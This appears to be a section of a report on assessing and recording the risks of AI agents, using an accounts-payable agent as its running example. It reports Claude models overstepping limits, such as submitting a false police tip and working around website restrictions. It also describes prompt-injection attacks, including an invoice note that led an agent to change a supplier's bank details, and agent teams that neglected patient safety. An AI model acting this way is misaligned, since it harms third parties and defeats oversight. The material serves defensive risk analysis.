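Anthropic does report how many transcripts it searched for the more serious cybersecurity incidents. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and identified three incidents. A set of transcripts missing from that scan contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no others as severe. Three in 141,000 is about 2,500 times the rate of four in 481 million. Neither rate is much use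 for estimating how often a company's own agent would cause such an incident, because all four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner and connected to the internet by mistake.

The false police tip had a more mundane cause. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and wrote in a form that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby. The page contained no such description. The model submitted the form without a name or contact details.

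The tip did little damage. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. But Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police in October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The accounts-payable agent, working every day, would make 14,400 payments if a fault went unnoticed for 72 days.

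Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, none of the October cases involved customer data, and Park adds that none involved the company's internal systems. The harm fell mostly on universities, public agencies and the police. A company that asked the three domain questions only about its own data, records and accounts would have recorded almost nothing. The questions need to cover other people's systems too, at least for any agent that can reach the internet.

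Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In tests, its new tools blocked every case in the report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is only weak evidence that the tools would block new ones. According to Park, Anthropic also thinks that clearer task descriptions might have prevented some of the failures, but accepts that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

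### Recording one failure that crosses all three domains

Suppose a fraudster poses as a supplier and emails the accounts-payable agent new bank details. The agent uses the old script's login to change the supplier list, then pays a €4,800 invoice into the fraudster's account. The payment reference includes the real supplier's contract number. The agent has changed a list that nobody meant it to change, which is a failure of access control. Operational integrity has also failed, because the list is now wrong and the money is gone. The fraudster has also learned a contract number, a data governance matter.

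If each department enters the fraud in its own register, the company appears to have suffered three frauds. Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, a method for deciding whether and how to deploy an agent for a particular use, recommend keeping such a chain of causes as "one linked scenario". The scenario gets a primary domain, which helps to settle who owns it, and the record keeps what it depends on separate from the harm it causes. For this fraud, with invented costs, the entry might be:

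| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A forged email leads the agent to change a supplier's bank details and pay a fraudster |
| Primary domain | Access control |
| Other domains affected | Operational integrity, data governance |
| Losses | €4,800 paid to the fraudster, €500 to check and correct the list, €700 for legal advice on the disclosure |
| Total, counted once | €6,000 |

Three separate entries of €6,000 would add up to €18,000. Counting only the €4,800 would also be wrong, because correcting the list and handling the disclosure cost extra. The company should add up all the different costs, counting each once.

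Access control is the primary domain because removing the old editing right would stop the chain of events earliest. Another company might assign the entry to the payments team, which would be fine as long as it treated similar cases the same way. The leak through the payment reference still needs its own entry, because it can happen in a genuine payment and removing the editing right would not prevent it.

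### The seven domains of AI-GRACE

Cuneo and colleagues use seven domains where this section uses three. The comparison below is approximate.

| AI-GRACE domain | What it covers | Nearest of the three domains |
|---|---|---|
| Mission and value | Poor adoption, failed tasks, delay, costs above the benefit | None |
| AI behaviour and authority | Bad reasoning, wrong tools, drifting goals or unauthorised attempts, all without an attacker | Access control, operational integrity |
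| Safety and human impact | Harmful reliance, manipulation, unfair treatment, physical or psychological harm | None |
| Cybersecurity | An adversary who compromises or misuses the agent or connected systems | All three |
| Privacy | Improper collection, inference, retention or disclosure of personal information | Data governance |
| Operational resilience | Failures of availability, capacity, recovery or maintenance | Operational integrity |
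| Legal, regulatory and policy | Failure to meet an obligation that applies | None directly |

The longer list covers risks that the three domains miss. An agent that pays every invoice correctly but costs more than the clerks it replaced has not breached anything, so only the mission and value domain would include the problem. Cuneo and colleagues put resource costs in that domain when they defeat the agent's economic purpose, and under resilience when they threaten continued service.

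The seven domains are awkward for a finance team because some depend on the cause of a failure and others on its effect. If the accounts-payable agent overpays because it misread an amount, the risk belongs under AI behaviour. If it overpays because of a forged invoice, the risk belongs under cybersecurity. Either way, the same team has to recover the money. A competitor's prices fall under data governance but not privacy, because they aren't personal information. Cuneo and colleagues call their domains "proposed coverage prompts" and illustrate the method with a fictional bank, so no one yet knows whether seven domains lead to better decisions than three. It seems sensible to use the seven to look for missing risks and the three to decide who owns each risk.

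### Risks from how people use an agent's work

Harmful reliance is one of the risks with no obvious place in the three domains, and it may be one of the largest. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) tried to anticipate the risks of using agents in particular jobs. They took 2,078 computer-based tasks from O*NET, a US government database of occupations, covering 209 job roles in 20 industries. The language model gpt-4o-mini wrote up to five risk scenarios for each task, 8,356 in total, which were labelled by severity and by whether the agent assisted a worker or did the task alone.

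La Malfa and colleagues then asked 45 workers from 10 job roles to judge 450 of the scenarios. On average, the workers rated them 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility and 3.94 for how well they matched the task. A language model from a different family rated the full set higher, with averages of 4.81 and 4.60. To build their list of 15 risk categories, the researchers added 222 incidents from public databases and 11 failures from a test of several agents working together.

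Erroneous actions by agents, including misinterpretations and incorrect recommendations, were the largest category, at 30.6% of scenarios. This category also had the most severe risks, many of which arose where people and agents worked together. Capability erosion, in which workers gradually lose their skills or their ability to oversee the agent, was second at 21.3%. Both categories occurred mostly when the agent assisted a person. When the agent worked alone, the risks shifted towards operational failures and financial losses.

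These percentages describe scenarios that a model wrote, not accident rates. Only 233 of the 8,589 cases behind the categories (2.7%) were real incidents or test failures. The model's prompt also listed human interaction as one of three layers of risk to consider, which may partly explain why so many scenarios involved people. A plausible scenario may still be rare. Although the study is good evidence that a risk register should contain such risks, it is poor evidence that they make up half of a company's risk.

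The owners of data governance, operational integrity and access control detect some of these risks. If the accounts-payable agent recommends paying a €7,000 invoice twice and a clerk agrees, the error ends up in the payment records, and the person responsible for operational integrity will eventually find it. Capability erosion may leave nothing to find. Suppose the clerk checks every large invoice carefully in January and approves them all at a glance by June. The clerk still has the right login, the data is where it should be, and the ledger may be correct for months, so all three owners would report that the approval control was working.

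A company could add a fourth domain for people's judgement and skills, owned by the head of the department that uses the agent. The head of finance, for example, could occasionally put a false invoice for more than €5,000 into the approval queue, with the transfer blocked, and record how often the clerks caught it.

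## Risks from combined capabilities and connected agents

The GovTech register lists risks separately for each capability. This works for harms that need only one capability, such as deleting a file, but some harms need several. For example, if an agent can read emails from strangers, look up confidential prices and send messages, a thief could email it instructions to look up the prices and send them out. Removing any one of the three capabilities would prevent the theft. An assessor who rated each capability separately could reasonably accept all three, and so approve an agent that is vulnerable to this attack.

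### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, published in June 2025, the software developer Simon Willison gave the usual name to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out (Willison, 2025). An attacker can exploit this combination to steal private data because a model receives everything as one sequence of text and can't reliably separate its operator's instructions from those in an email. Willison names more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such leaks, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and ChatGPT. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took out, but a company that connects tools from several suppliers has no vendor to do this for it.

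Willison distrusts filters that vendors advertise as catching 95% of attacks. If each malicious email had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who sent 14 would more likely than not succeed at least once.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as a person's approval. "Change state" covers altering a record or moving money, so Meta's third property is broader than Willison's. This matters for payments because a fraudster can profit without any data leaving the company.

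The accounts-payable agent has all three properties. It reads emails from outsiders, consults the ledger and sends money. Payments above €5,000 comply with the rule because a person approves them, but smaller ones don't.

Every way of complying has a drawback. The company could accept emails only from known suppliers, but that wouldn't help if a fraudster had taken over a supplier's mailbox. It could cut the agent off from the ledger, but then the agent couldn't check whether the company owes the money. Staff could approve all 200 payments a day, but Meta warns that people may confirm such requests blindly. The most practical option may be to let the agent pay only bank accounts that staff have already checked, with ordinary code filling in the payment reference. At worst, a forged email could then cause a wrong payment to a real supplier, and the company would have a fair chance of getting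 the money back.

The rule covers only the most serious consequences of prompt injection. Meta says the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, so an agent that followed it could still pay €4,800 on an invoice for €480. A company needs both the rule and a register.

### How common the combination is

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, examined 12,230 tools across 1,360 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. They looked for tools that bring in outside content, read private data or send data out. They found at least one such tool in 370 servers (27.2%), but only two servers had all three kinds.

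Companies usually connect several servers to one agent, which makes the combination more likely than it looks from those figures. Based on Zhao and colleagues' counts, three servers picked at random would have about a 1% chance of together supplying all three abilities, and ten would have about a 21% chance. The real chance is probably higher, because companies pick tools that complement each other, such as email and file access.

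*Quantifying MCP Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, by Yosef, a co-founder of the security company Pynt, gives much higher figures. It rates 9% of single servers as high-risk, rising to 52% for three servers and 92% for ten. Yosef required only two conditions to rate a setup high-risk, a sensitive capability and input from an untrusted source. *MCP Poses Security Risks* points out that Yosef did not disclose the formula. In the sample, 72% of servers had a sensitive capability, 13% accepted untrusted input and 9% did both. Picking servers at random at those rates would give about 33% for three servers and 75% for ten, so the published figures must depend on a further assumption.

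Nearly all finished products combine private data, untrusted content and outbound action. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, published by the security company Adversa AI, rates 100 commercial and publicly available agents on public evidence, and 98 of them had this combination, according to Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' figure of two servers in 1,360, because they counted individual parts rather than whole products. Since almost every agent has the combination, it is little help in ranking them. Buyers have to compare the agents' controls instead, which is also hard because 83% of the defences that vendors claimed had no independent verification.

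Agents with this combination of capabilities do not always leak data. *MCPHunt* (2026) measured how often agents connected to several servers moved data in ways that broke a policy, and found rates from 11.5% to 41.3% across five models. Extra instructions in the prompt reduced the rate to as little as 0.3%, although the effect varied between models.

### When the capabilities sit in different agents

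Dividing the work so that no single agent has all three properties does not always remove the risk. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, tested this approach on a team of five agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. One reads email, one checks invoices, one approves payments, one makes them, and a coordinator hands out the work. The team breaks the Rule of Two even though each agent follows it, because the agents pass text to one another.

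Alhindi's check draws the agents as a graph, with an arrow from one agent to another if the first can pass text to the second, directly or through a shared record. The check traces every agent that untrusted text can reach, then every agent that private data can reach. If any agent in both groups can change state, the team breaks the rule. Four of the five agents were in both groups and could change state.

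Alhindi then sent the team a genuine invoice with a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and the coordinator changed the account in seven. No money went to the attacker, because the team had approved each invoice with the old account on file, but the next payment would have gone to the new account.

Alhindi then replaced the email agent with an ordinary program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each email. In 40 further runs, no part of the note reached any agent. The failure rate of seven in 40 can't be generalised, because Alhindi tested only one team, one malicious email and one fairly old model, gpt-4o-mini. The result of the graph check is more robust because it doesn't depend on how often a model follows the note's instructions.

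The company with the accounts-payable agent could install a similar program. It would also stop the leak through the payment reference, because the request for a competitor's price would never reach the model. The program would reject badly scanned invoices that a model can read, and a clerk would have to enter those by hand.

### How failures spread through a dependency graph

Narayanan and Nagaraj use a graph instead of text to trace failures. An arrow in the graph runs from agent A to agent B if B uses A's output or calls A as a tool. B's ancestors are all the agents from which a chain of arrows leads to B. When an agent fails its behavioural test, the system blocks every agent that has a failed or blocked ancestor, including agents that passed their own tests.

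The system also calculates a composite score for each agent. It starts from the agent's own risk score, which comes from the Degree of Autonomy formula, and adds penalties:

composite score = own score + 15 × (failed ancestors) + 5 × (blocked ancestors)

In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, 15 one-way links connected the bank's 17 invented agents. The researchers forced AG-01, which executes trades, to fail its test, and the system blocked six other agents. One was AG-15, which formats reports. It was blocked because it uses output from AG-09 and AG-10, and AG-10 depends on AG-05, which depends on AG-01.

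| Part of AG-15's score | Status | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Its own risk score | Passed its own test | 4.80 |
| AG-01 | Failed | 15.00 |
| AG-05 | Blocked | 5.00 |
| AG-10 | Blocked | 5.00 |
| AG-03, AG-04 and AG-09 | Passed | 0.00 |
| Composite score | | 29.80 |

The report formatter's total is slightly above the 29.00 of AG-03, which reports the bank's capital, but that doesn't make the formatter more dangerous, because the composite score adds an agent's potential for harm to its position in the graph. Narayanan and Nagaraj use the score only to show how deeply the failure has affected an agent, and they sensibly keep it out of the decision to block. If a penalty of 15 triggered blocking, three blocked ancestors would count the same as one failed ancestor, purely because of the numbers someone had chosen.

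The figure of six is not evidence about real banks. Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that their rule always blocks exactly the agents downstream of a failure, so once they had drawn the arrows and chosen AG-01, the result had to be six. Running the simulation confirms that the code follows the rule, but it can't show whether real failures spread along these arrows, how often they do, or whether blocking six agents prevents more harm than it causes. The paper's test of drift monitoring has the same weakness, because the monitor flagged exactly the seven agents into which the simulation had injected drift.

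Blocking could cause considerable disruption. Suppose the accounts-payable agent took its supplier list from another agent that registers new suppliers. If the registration agent failed a test, all 200 of the day's payments would stop, including those to suppliers the company had paid for years. The rule applies equally to every arrow, however little the downstream agent depends on what it receives.

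Loops are another difficulty, because each agent in a loop is its own ancestor. Narayanan and Nagaraj handle them by copying each agent once for every round, up to a fixed limit. If the accounts-payable agent and a checking agent could exchange an invoice three times, the graph would contain six points, with arrows running only from earlier rounds to later ones. This makes the calculation possible but may not change much in practice. A behavioural test applies to an agent rather than to one round of its work, so a failure would presumably affect all three copies and stop the whole exchange. The simulated bank had no loops, so the simulation did not test this method.

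The direction of the arrows also matters. When a coordinator calls a payment agent as a tool, the arrow runs from the payment agent to the coordinator, so a failed coordinator would not block the payment agent that takes its orders. The company could add an arrow the other way, since an order is also an output, but that creates a loop. Alhindi's graph avoids the problem because it follows text in whichever direction the text moves.

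### Failures that need more than one agent

Some agents can fail together even when they are not connected, for example because they run on the same model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute in Australia, describes this and five other ways in which agents can fail as a group. It considers only systems in which one organisation controls every agent. Even in such systems, the researchers write, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The examples below are invented and involve a company with several agents in its finance department.

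| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent's error spreads and others reinforce it | A misread €4,800 enters the ledger, and a forecasting agent postpones other payments to cover it |
| Communication failures | Agents misinterpret messages, lose information or go round in circles | A purchasing agent's message says to hold a payment until Friday, but a summary drops the date |
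| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same input | The payment agent and the checking agent misread the same invoice layout |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce an error instead of judging independently | A checking agent drops a correct objection after two other agents accept the amount |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent acts on wrong assumptions about another's knowledge, goals or behaviour | The payment agent pays as though the purchasing agent had confirmed delivery, which it had not |
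| Mixed motive dynamics | Each agent does well by its own goal and the overall result is worse | One agent delays payments to save cash while another promises early payment for a discount |

Monoculture collapse matters most for a company that relies on one agent to check another. Suppose the payment agent misreads 1% of invoices and an independent checker misses 1% of those errors. At 200 payments a day, one error would get through about every 50 days. If both agents misread the same invoices, two errors would get through every day. Readers of a risk register that lists the checker as a control can't tell these cases apart unless the register also records which model each agent uses.

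Reid and colleagues leave each organisation to assess the severity of harm because it depends on how the system is used. They focus on unreliable agents and say little about deceptive ones. To estimate likelihood, they recommend starting with simulations, then exposing the system to real consequences in stages. This advice is reasonable, but risk managers still have no numbers for the six additional risks.

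The Gradient Institute's later report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), covers agents that deal with other organisations. It distinguishes three settings by how much common governance the agents have. Under singular governance, one organisation controls all of them. Under federated governance, several organisations use a shared environment with agreed rules. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

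The company has less control in each successive setting. Suppose a supplier replaces its billing clerk with an agent, and both companies join an invoicing platform. The company can still suspend its own agent, but it can't inspect the supplier's agent, test it or learn that the model behind it has changed. The two agents also serve different interests. The supplier's agent might find that invoices below €5,000 get paid fastest and start splitting its bills, without breaking any of the platform's rules. The company would then need the platform's operator to change the rules, and on the open internet there might be no operator.

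### Teams compared with single agents

The best measurements of how a team of AI agents can go wrong come from Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*. They gave the same task either to one agent or to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated the comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times.

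In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching the required 27 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them.

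Teams of agents built less safe programs than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower, which means they missed about 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

The pattern changed when the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different job.

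Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but the difference fell to 4 points when the researchers controlled for those three behaviours.

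In that analysis, the Claude model that labelled the behaviours in the transcripts already knew how each run had turned out, which could have biased its labels. It had to support every label with a quotation, which limits the bias but may not remove it. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

The experiments with remedies are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the team and measured what happened. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help either, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better but unevenly. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document of safety requirements that the project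 manager wrote before work began. It brought teams back to about the level of single agents in every case except Opus 4.6 on the news task, which stayed 8 points behind.

A further test used ten consulting assignments, some ethically dubious, such as helping a client get around sanctions. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above a single agent's, and adding a safety document raised it further. Most of the other models started with a smaller gap between the team's score and the single agent's.

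The size of the gaps may not be typical. Srinivasan and colleagues chose the two programming tasks because earlier work had found a gap there, and they tested only Claude models. They also treat the single agent's choice as the right one, although a hospital might reasonably weigh cost against missed cases differently. Still, the failure of peer review should worry any company that plans to make its agents safer by having them check each other.

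The safety lead also adds a risk. It can change any file, which gives it more access than any other member of the team, so a forged email that reached it could do the most damage. If the company split its accounts-payable agent into a team, it could make one agent responsible for the whole payment and let it stop a payment but not send or alter one. The lead in the study had broader powers, so the company would have to test whether this was enough.

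## Autonomy: what it means and how it is measured

Many methods for scoring agents include a rating for autonomy, but people use the word to mean at least three things: how much a company lets an agent do without a person's involvement, how much the agent does in practice without it, and how long a job the agent can finish without help. An agent can have a lot of one and little of another, so a rating of "high autonomy" is of little use to a risk manager who doesn't know which one it describes.

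### Freedom granted, freedom used and ability

A company grants its accounts-payable agent freedom by letting it pay invoices of up to €5,000 without approval. If the agent asks a clerk about a third of those invoices because the scans are poor, it uses less freedom than it has. The agent's ability is separate from both, because it would read invoices just as well if the company cut the limit to €50.

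In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They argue that developers can choose this separately from the agent's capabilities. For example, a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised.

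Agents often work with less autonomy than their abilities would allow. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of these stretches of work last about 45 seconds or less, and only one in 1,000 lasts longer than about 42 minutes. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours.

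The two figures are not directly comparable, as Anthropic acknowledges. METR measures the time a person would need, while Anthropic measures the time the agent takes, and an agent may do five hours of human work in 40 minutes. The trend in Anthropic's data is better evidence. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45, without jumping when a new model came out. This suggests that people were gradually giving the agent more to do, and that its ability had not been the limiting factor.

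An agent can also use freedom that nobody granted, as the Claude models did when they worked around restrictions on other people's websites.

### The scales

Engineers were rating the autonomy of machines long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) traces today's scales to the ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues later refined it into a more general model of how people and automation share work. The levels of driving automation that carmakers use belong to the same tradition.

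Feng and colleagues base their five levels on the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when asked, and may suggest actions | Plans the work and makes the decisions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the agent's work or takes it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for expertise and preferences | Gives feedback, asks for changes or pauses the agent |
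| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck or an action is consequential | Approves, refuses or supplies missing credentials |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

To show that the level is a design choice, they describe one agent at all five levels. Each time it has the same model and tools, and the user asks for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At level 3, the agent might ask what kind of report the user wants. At level 4, it chooses a casual document with bullet points and asks only for confirmation.

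The "user" in this scale is whoever made the request, which can be another AI agent. A payment agent that needs a coordinating agent's approval would therefore be at level 4 even if no person saw the payments. A company that adopts the scale should record whether the approver is human.

The OECD's framework for classifying AI systems, first published in 2022, uses four degrees of autonomy taken from aviation (OECD, 2024). The degrees depend on what happens between a system's output and the resulting action.

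| Degree | When the system acts on its output |
|---|---|
| No action autonomy | Never; a person uses the output or ignores it |
| Low | If a person agrees |
| Medium | Unless a person vetoes it |
| High | Without any human involvement |

The two scales correspond only partly. An agent at Feng and colleagues' level 4 asks for approval of consequential actions, which counts as low autonomy on the OECD's scale, and does everything else by itself, which counts as high. The OECD's ratings depend on office procedure as much as on software. In its slides, the OECD (2022) classes a credit-scoring system used by bank employees as medium autonomy. If the bank required an employee to confirm each decision, the same software would be classed as low.

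### Where the scales give the wrong answer

Suppose the clerk who approves payments above €5,000 clears 30 of them in five minutes, or one every ten seconds. The clerk is probably not reading the invoices. The agent is still at level 4, and the OECD would still count these payments as low autonomy because a person approved them. But a forged invoice for €50,000 would now go through about as easily as one for €500.

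Feng and colleagues recognise the problem of "meaningless rubber stamping" and leave it as an open question. They also warn that a misaligned agent could take advantage of an inattentive user by gradually getting them to approve riskier actions. Their definition can't reflect either problem because it depends on how developers designed the agent, and the design hasn't changed. The company therefore also has to measure how carefully the clerk reviews payments. The share of payments refused is a poor measure, since a clerk who refuses nothing may be working with a very accurate agent. The test with false invoices suggested earlier would distinguish this clerk from an inattentive one.

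The accounts-payable agent's normal set-up is hard to score for a different reason: the agent makes small payments without review but is supervised on large ones. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the whole agent gets a 4. On the OECD's, its autonomy is high for small payments and low for large ones, which is more informative, but the company still needs to know how many payments and how much money fall into each group. Suppose 190 of the day's 200 payments average €1,000 and the other ten average €50,000. The agent then makes 95% of payments without review, but they account for only 28% of the money. Averaging the two groups into a single "medium" rating would hide both figures. The company needs the first to estimate how many errors will slip through and the second to estimate the largest possible loss.

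Timeouts are easier to overlook. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents. One AutoGen setting controls how often an agent seeks human input. When it is set to "always", the agent asks after every step, but if the developer has also set an automatic reply, the agent may continue after a delay without an answer. An assessor who checked only the input setting would wrongly conclude that a person controlled every step.

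On the OECD's scale, a timeout of this kind raises autonomy from low to medium, because the agent no longer needs approval and can act unless someone vetoes the action. If nobody is there to veto it, autonomy is high. If the accounts-payable agent asked for approval of a €7,000 payment at 18:00 on a Friday and treated four hours of silence as consent, the money would go out at 22:00, and a clerk who refused the request on Monday would be too late to stop it.

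Treating silence as refusal is safer, but a late approval can still cause harm. The supplier may have resent the invoice in the meantime, and the company could pay both copies. An approval that arrives after the request has expired should therefore be invalid, so that the agent has to check the ledger and ask again.

### Measuring autonomy in use

Anthropic's study covers how people supervise Claude Code and what agents built on Anthropic's models do for other companies. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. This share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

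Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from approving each step in advance to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but some of the change may come from users learning that they can turn off Claude Code's default approval requests, and experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Interruptions also show only that someone was watching at those moments, not whether anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns.

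The agent also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, so the total number of questions gives a company little assurance that an agent will ask before doing something risky.

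To study agents built by other companies, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API in late 2025 and early 2026 and had Claude classify them. Nearly half were for software engineering. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

These figures probably overstate how well agents are supervised. When Anthropic checked the classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. People were involved in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. Individual agents can also differ greatly from the average. If the accounts-payable agent makes four tool calls for each payment and one of them sends the money, a quarter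 of its calls are hard to reverse, about 30 times the average.

Usage data exists only once an agent is running. Cihon and colleagues wanted a cheaper method that could be used before then, so they rated agents by reading their code. Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: the actions available, the environment the agent runs in, how its steps are organised, how it consults people and how easily someone can monitor it. Eight of the ten could run arbitrary code, and seven never consulted the user after starting.

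The researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Overall agreement was respectable, at 0.64. They agreed fairly well on how the agent consults people (0.65) but poorly on what actions it can take (0.30), partly because developers add their own tools and other software. The poor agreement on actions is a serious weakness for a risk assessment, since the actions determine how much damage the agent can do.

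One of the ten, GPT-Academic, always consulted its user but got the highest rating for its actions, environment and organisation. Feng and colleagues would say it has low autonomy but a lot of agency, their term for the capacity to act. Cihon and colleagues count all of this as autonomy, so they could call the same program highly autonomous. Reading code also shows only how much freedom an agent has been given. For the accounts-payable agent, it would reveal the €5,000 limit and any timeout, but not that the clerk approves everything without reading it.

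Feng and colleagues propose a test in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, with a person on standby. If it doesn't reach a chosen success rate, it tries again with a user who can only approve or refuse, then with one who also gives advice, and so on. The least user involvement it needs to reach that rate determines its autonomy level. They suggest that an outside body could use such tests to issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate if a new tool or environment invalidated it.

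The test doesn't quite measure autonomy as defined. An agent can fail the solo round because its developers made it wait for approval or because it makes too many mistakes. It gets the same lower level either way, although the two problems need different fixes. A company could tell them apart by recording why each task failed.

### Does more autonomy mean more risk?

Many risk scores rise with autonomy, on the basis of an argument that usually goes like this:

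1. An agent with more autonomy faces fewer checks, so people stop fewer of its errors.
2. It takes more actions before anyone detects a fault.
3. It can reach more data, money and systems, so each fault can do more harm.
4. Therefore, more autonomy means more risk.

The premise about checks is true only if the checks work. Suppose the accounts-payable agent gets 1% of its payments wrong, or ten a week. If a clerk reviewed every payment and caught 80% of the errors, two a week would get through. If the clerk approved everything unread, all ten would get through, just as they would with no approval step. Feng and colleagues add that involving a person can make results worse when the information is too complex for that person to follow. Anthropic concludes that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic has an interest in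 that conclusion because it sells agents, and its evidence comes mostly from programmers, who can test an agent's output more easily than a clerk can tell whether an invoice is genuine.

The number of actions an agent takes before the company detects a fault depends on the company's monitoring as well as on the agent's freedom. If a fault affected every payment and the company compared its ledger with the bank's records each night, up to 200 payments would be wrong, compared with up to 4,000 if it checked once every 20 working days. The agent has the same autonomy in both cases, so the company can reduce the risk by checking more often, without having a person approve more payments.

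The main source on wider reach is *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* by Su, Luo and colleagues (2025). They compare traditional AI, standalone language models and agents on six dimensions, including control of resources and impact on the outside world, and find that agents carry the most risk. They also describe five levels of agent. Level 1 is a simple question-answering bot with no memory. By level 3, agents plan, remember and coordinate tools, which exposes them to tool misuse and to attackers who plant false memories. At level 4, they revise their own strategies and may reinforce their own errors.

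This is a useful catalogue of threats, but its levels mostly measure capability. A level 3 agent would remain at level 3 even if a company required approval for every action it took. The top level combines full autonomy with alignment to human values, so the scale has no obvious place for a fully autonomous agent that openly pursues the wrong goal. The survey also gives examples of each threat but not how often it occurs, so it can't show how much risk each level adds.

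Agents with more freedom do tend to have more reach, though the agent with only a calculator is an exception. An agent that works alone for hours needs passwords and tools that a supervised one could request when necessary, and Feng and colleagues note that storing them adds security risk.

In Anthropic's sample, the riskiest uses were often not the most autonomous. Claude rated each tool call from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the ratings over groups of similar calls. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while routine checks on whether a system was running scored 1.1 and 8.0. These scores are still consistent with the argument that more autonomy makes any particular agent riskier. People presumably give agents the most autonomy where mistakes matter least, which could hide the relationship when all agents are compared.

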